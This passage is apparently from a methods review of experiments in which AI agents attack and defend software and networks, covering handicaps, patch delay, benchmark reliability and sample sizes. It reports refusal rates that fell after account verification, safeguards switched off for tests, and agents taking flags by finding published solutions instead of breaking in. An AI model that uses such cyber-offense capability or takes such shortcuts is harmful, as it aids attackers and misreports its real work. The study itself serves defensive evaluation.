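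In a separate test with no defender, alias1 captured the flag in 2 of 15 attempts (13.3%) without guidance and 6 of 14 with the digest. (The abstract gives the starting rate as 20.0%, which was the rate with a simpler, rule-based digest.) The difference between the unguided and digest-guided attempts could also be luck (p ≈ 0.11). If it is real, guidance may help an attacker against a passive target but not against an active opponent. The researchers suggest that a guided attacker keeps trying a recommended route after the defender has closed it.

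#### Head starts and information

The same design could be used to test many other conditions. On the professional networks, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the defender a 30-minute head start in every defended run, so their results can't show how much the head start helped. Repeating the exercise with head starts of 0, 10, 30 and 60 minutes would show how much each one reduces the attacker's success.

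An experimenter could give the source code to neither side, only the attacker, only the defender, or both. Comparing these four conditions would show whether publishing code helps attackers more than defenders, at least for that model and those targets. The experimenter could also vary how much each side knows about the flaw. Zhang and colleagues did this for attackers in BountyBench, starting with no information, then adding the type of weakness, the title of the original bug report and finally the whole report. Attackers succeeded more often with each addition, so withholding information from one side could put it at a large disadvantage.

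*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* tested a smaller change, telling agents where in the code to look. The hints raised average repair scores in three of five software environments and made no difference in the other two. In a further experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the hints improved results in one of nine repair comparisons. In seven attack comparisons, they improved one result and worsened two. These counts are too small to show which role gains more.

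*RangeFactory* (2026) offers a good way to hold other conditions constant. Its benchmark places each of 287 attack routes in four matched networks, for a total of 1,148 exercises, and varies how much the attacker knows. It has no defender, but if one were added, an experimenter could change a single condition across hundreds of matched targets.

#### Patch delay

Patch delay needs more care because attackers can use a released fix to find the flaw. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents compiled programs from before and after a security fix, without source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent identified the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and built a working exploit in 20. The developers had switched off the models' safeguards for the main tests, so ordinary users might get lower scores.

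In one set of matches, the defender could install its fix immediately, after an hour or after a day, while the attacker receives the compiled update as soon as the supplier releases it. In a second set, the attacker would not see the update. Comparing the two sets would distinguish the harm caused by leaving a machine unpatched for longer from the harm caused by revealing the flaw.

Without such a comparison, even a lopsided result is hard to interpret. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, GPT-5.6 Sol agents took turns attacking and repairing the same software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. But every attacker could read each repair before trying again, so the result doesn't show how much reading the repairs helped. The attacker also won whenever a repair failed to build or broke the software, and the researchers examined only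 five rounds in detail.

### Measuring the handicap

A handicap is the extra time, money or computing power that the weaker side needs to reach parity. For a one-sided match, parity could mean that attacks succeed half the time. The handicap is more informative than a success rate because it measures the offense-defense balance directly, in minutes or dollars.

Suppose that in each of two exercises attacks succeed 30% of the time when both sides have $10 to spend. In the log-odds model, the attacker starts at −0.85. If each doubling of the attacker's budget adds k to the log-odds, the attacker needs

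2^(0.85/k)

times the defender's budget to reach 50%. With k = 0.85, twice the budget is enough. With k = 0.2, the attacker needs about 19 times as much, or $190. The success rates are identical, but the second exercise favors the defender far more.

Real agents differ a lot in how much they gain from extra money. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find a flaw in a large program, trigger it and repair it. Raising the budget from $5 to $10 increased GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate from 14.5% to 20.7%, but Sonnet 4.5's only from 10.4% to 10.6%. If Sonnet 4.5 gained as little in a match against itself, doubling the losing side's budget would achieve almost nothing.

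Extra money may also help one task much more than another. For Opus 4.6, removing the $10 limit raised the share of programs in which it could trigger a flaw from 39.7% to 66.3%. When it was given the flaw and only had to repair it, removing the limit raised its success rate from 84.1% to just 85.8%. Kassianik and colleagues found that doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score for investigating an attack by only 0.9 points (95% interval −4.9 to 6.9). A defender that gains so little from a larger budget might never reach parity by spending more.

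Time is harder to use as a handicap than money, because the opponent can also use any minutes added to the match. If the attacker doesn't know its spending limit, one run can give results for several attacker budgets, because the amount spent by the time it broke in shows whether a smaller budget would have been enough. This doesn't work for the defender's budget, because a defender with less money would have stopped sooner, and the attacker might then have acted differently. The experimenter could instead double the defender's budget after every successful attack and halve it after every failed one. The budget would then hover around the level at which attacks succeed half the time.

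*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports a similar break-even point for simpler AI defenders, which are not language models. Every defensive action disrupted the network somewhat, so doing nothing was sometimes better. Against one type of attacker, the owner's losses from attacks would have had to be about 30% higher before any of the defenders was worth using. Against another, a trained defender would have been worth using even if those losses had been 30% lower. A break-even point is more useful to an organization than a win rate because the organization can compare it with its own losses from attacks and outages.

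A handicap still depends on the exercise, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument about investment suggests that it may also change as both sides spend more. An experimenter should therefore measure it at several spending levels, for example with the defender's budget at $10, $100 and $1,000.

### Comparing generations of models

Playing each new model against itself in the same exercise shows whether the balance is moving toward attack or defense. Any advantage the exercise's rules give one side cancels out in the comparison if it is the same for the old and new models. Matching the new attacker against the old defender, and the old attacker against the new defender, would show which role's performance had changed.

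Separate tests of attack and repair suggest what such a comparison might find. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* ran two OpenAI models in the same harness, OpenCode, on the same 209 publicly known flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. The newer GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. The success rate rose by 19 percentage points for attack but only about 1 for repair, which counts against the prediction that the two roles improve equally. But this is only one pair of models, and the older one specialized in coding. Attacks also only had to reproduce a flaw's visible effects, such as a crash, which is much easier than taking over a machine.

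Several other things can look like a change in the models' skill.

#### Access and refusals

Kassianik and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol before and after their account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks. Its score on hacking challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, while its score for investigating attacks fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Before verification, it refused 106 of 117 attempts at the hacking challenges. The researchers warn that other conditions may have changed between the two tests. But someone who compared the 9.4% score with an older model's might have concluded that OpenAI's models had become worse at hacking.

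#### Prices and tasks

A fixed budget buys less work from a more expensive model. More than half of Opus 4.5's runs in CyberGym-E2E hit the $10 limit, and its success rate rose from 19.2% to 34.1% when the limit was removed. Shi and colleagues later tested newer models, after expanding the benchmark from 615 tasks to 920. The gap between GPT-5.4's repair rate of 87.1% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 58.5% may therefore partly reflect the change in tasks.

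#### Ceilings and weak checks

A test that is hard for older models may be too easy for newer ones. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the repair tasks in an earlier benchmark, SEC-bench, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Some of that score may come from memorized published fixes or from repairs that stop only the exploit used in the check.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much the check matters. It tested three Claude models on 112 flaws in the same harness. The share of repairs that stopped the exploit rose from 77.7% for Sonnet 4.0 to 90.2% for Opus 4.7, but about a third of the Opus repairs that stopped the exploit failed the software developers' own test. The share that passed both checks rose from 43.8% to about 61%, so about 39% of the Opus repairs still failed at least one.

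#### Memorized answers

A newer model may have seen more of the flaws, or their fixes, during training. Shi and colleagues checked this by comparing results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Opus 4.5 found and fixed a flaw in 19.4% of the earlier cases and 18.8% of the later ones, which suggests that memorization made little difference. For GPT-5.2 the rates were 21.7% and 13.0%, a larger gap but one that chance could still explain. Researchers who reuse one exercise for years would need to repeat this check for every model.

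### Placing same-model matches in a grid

In a full grid, every model attacks every model, including itself. The previous section used such a grid to show how results change when only one side gets a better model, and used the same-model cells to test for shared blind spots.

A grid covering every attacker-defender pairing of 12 models, with 385 matches in each cell, would take 55,440 matches. That would cost about $500,000 at $9 a match, which is what the Hack The Box contests cost in 2025. The 12 same-model cells alone would take 4,620 matches and cost about $42,000.

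An experimenter might not need to run every cell. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) describes a way to find good attack and defense strategies after measuring only 5% of the possible pairings. That would help someone choose a defender, but someone looking for shared blind spots would still need to run the same-model cells, because the effect would appear there.

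### Testing both roles on the same flaws

BountyBench offers another way to compare the roles without a live match. It scored agents separately on exploiting and patching the same 40 flaws. A patch had to stop a known exploit without breaking the software. Zhang and colleagues also set a detection task, in which an agent had to find a flaw and write an exploit that worked on the original software but not on a repaired version. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

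Two of the models appeared in more than one harness:

| Model | Harness | Flaws exploited | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Codex CLI | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 | Researchers' own | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking mode) | Researchers' own | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Both models were much better at patching than at exploiting in the AI companies' coding harnesses, but slightly better at exploiting in the researchers' own harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the companies' tools for reading and editing files help more with patching than with exploiting. Refusals complicate the comparison, because o3 refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI and almost never in the researchers' harness.

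These models date from 2025, and newer tests often find the opposite. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code exploited 80% of the 209 known flaws and repaired 57%. On one class of memory error, it exploited all 20 flaws but repaired 11. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71.0% of flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The model repaired 41.5%, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*.

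OpenAI thinks agents did best at exploitation because they had a clear goal, draining the funds, and could keep trying until they reached it. Some of the benchmark's tasks are also faulty. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found that at least four of the benchmark's "high severity" flaws could not be exploited in practice. The change in direction since BountyBench may therefore come from different tasks and definitions of success as much as from better models.

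Separate tests cost less than matches and make failures easier to explain, because the experimenter knows which flaw the agent was supposed to exploit or repair. But the experimenter usually tells both roles about the flaw, so these tests don't measure whether they could find it. In BountyBench, finding flaws was much harder than attacking or repairing known ones, and no agent passed more than 12.5% of the detection tasks. Separate tests also leave out the race between attacker and defender. Running both kinds of test on the same targets would help explain why a defender lost. If a model can repair a flaw in a separate test but loses to an attacker who uses that flaw in a match, it probably failed to find the flaw or repaired it too late.

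### How many matches are enough

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent matches needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The experiment therefore needs 770 matches, which would take about 190 hours at 15 minutes each, or more than 4,600 hours at six hours each. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a research unit in Cambridge, gives a slightly higher figure of 389 per condition. Larger effects need far fewer matches. Telling 50% from 70% takes 95 per condition, and telling 50% from 80% takes 40.

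An experiment that gives the change to only one team in a symmetric match can need fewer matches, because the expected result without the change is already known: each team should win half of the decisive matches. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% takes about 194 decisive matches, or about 390 matches in total if half end in ties. The experimenter should alternate which team starts first, so that any advantage from starting first isn't mistaken for an effect of the change.

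These figures assume independent matches, but matches on the same machine tend to have similar results. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for AI tests, notes that allowing for repeated tests of the same item can more than triple the standard error. If the correlation between matches on the same machine is 0.2, then 390 matches spread over ten machines are worth only about 45 independent ones, and no number of repeats on those machines would be worth more than 50.

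Running both conditions on every machine removes much of this problem, because a hard machine then lowers the attacker's success in both conditions. The experimenter still needs a varied set of machines, since a head start might matter a lot on one machine and not at all on another.

### What a report should state

To interpret a same-model result, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model and test dates, the level of access, and how often the model refused in each role
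- the harness, tools and instructions for each role, and any help from human operators
- what each side knew and controlled at the start, its budget of time and money, and any head start
- the definitions of a successful attack and a successful defense, which the researchers should fix before the first match
- whether the service still worked for legitimate users, and how the attacker did on the same targets without a defender
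- how the attacker obtained each flag, since some agents find a published solution instead of breaking in (for *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), two AI judges read agents' logs from four hacking benchmarks to check this)
- the number of matches, distinct targets and discarded runs, with the time of every break-in and patch, so that others can recount the results under different definitions
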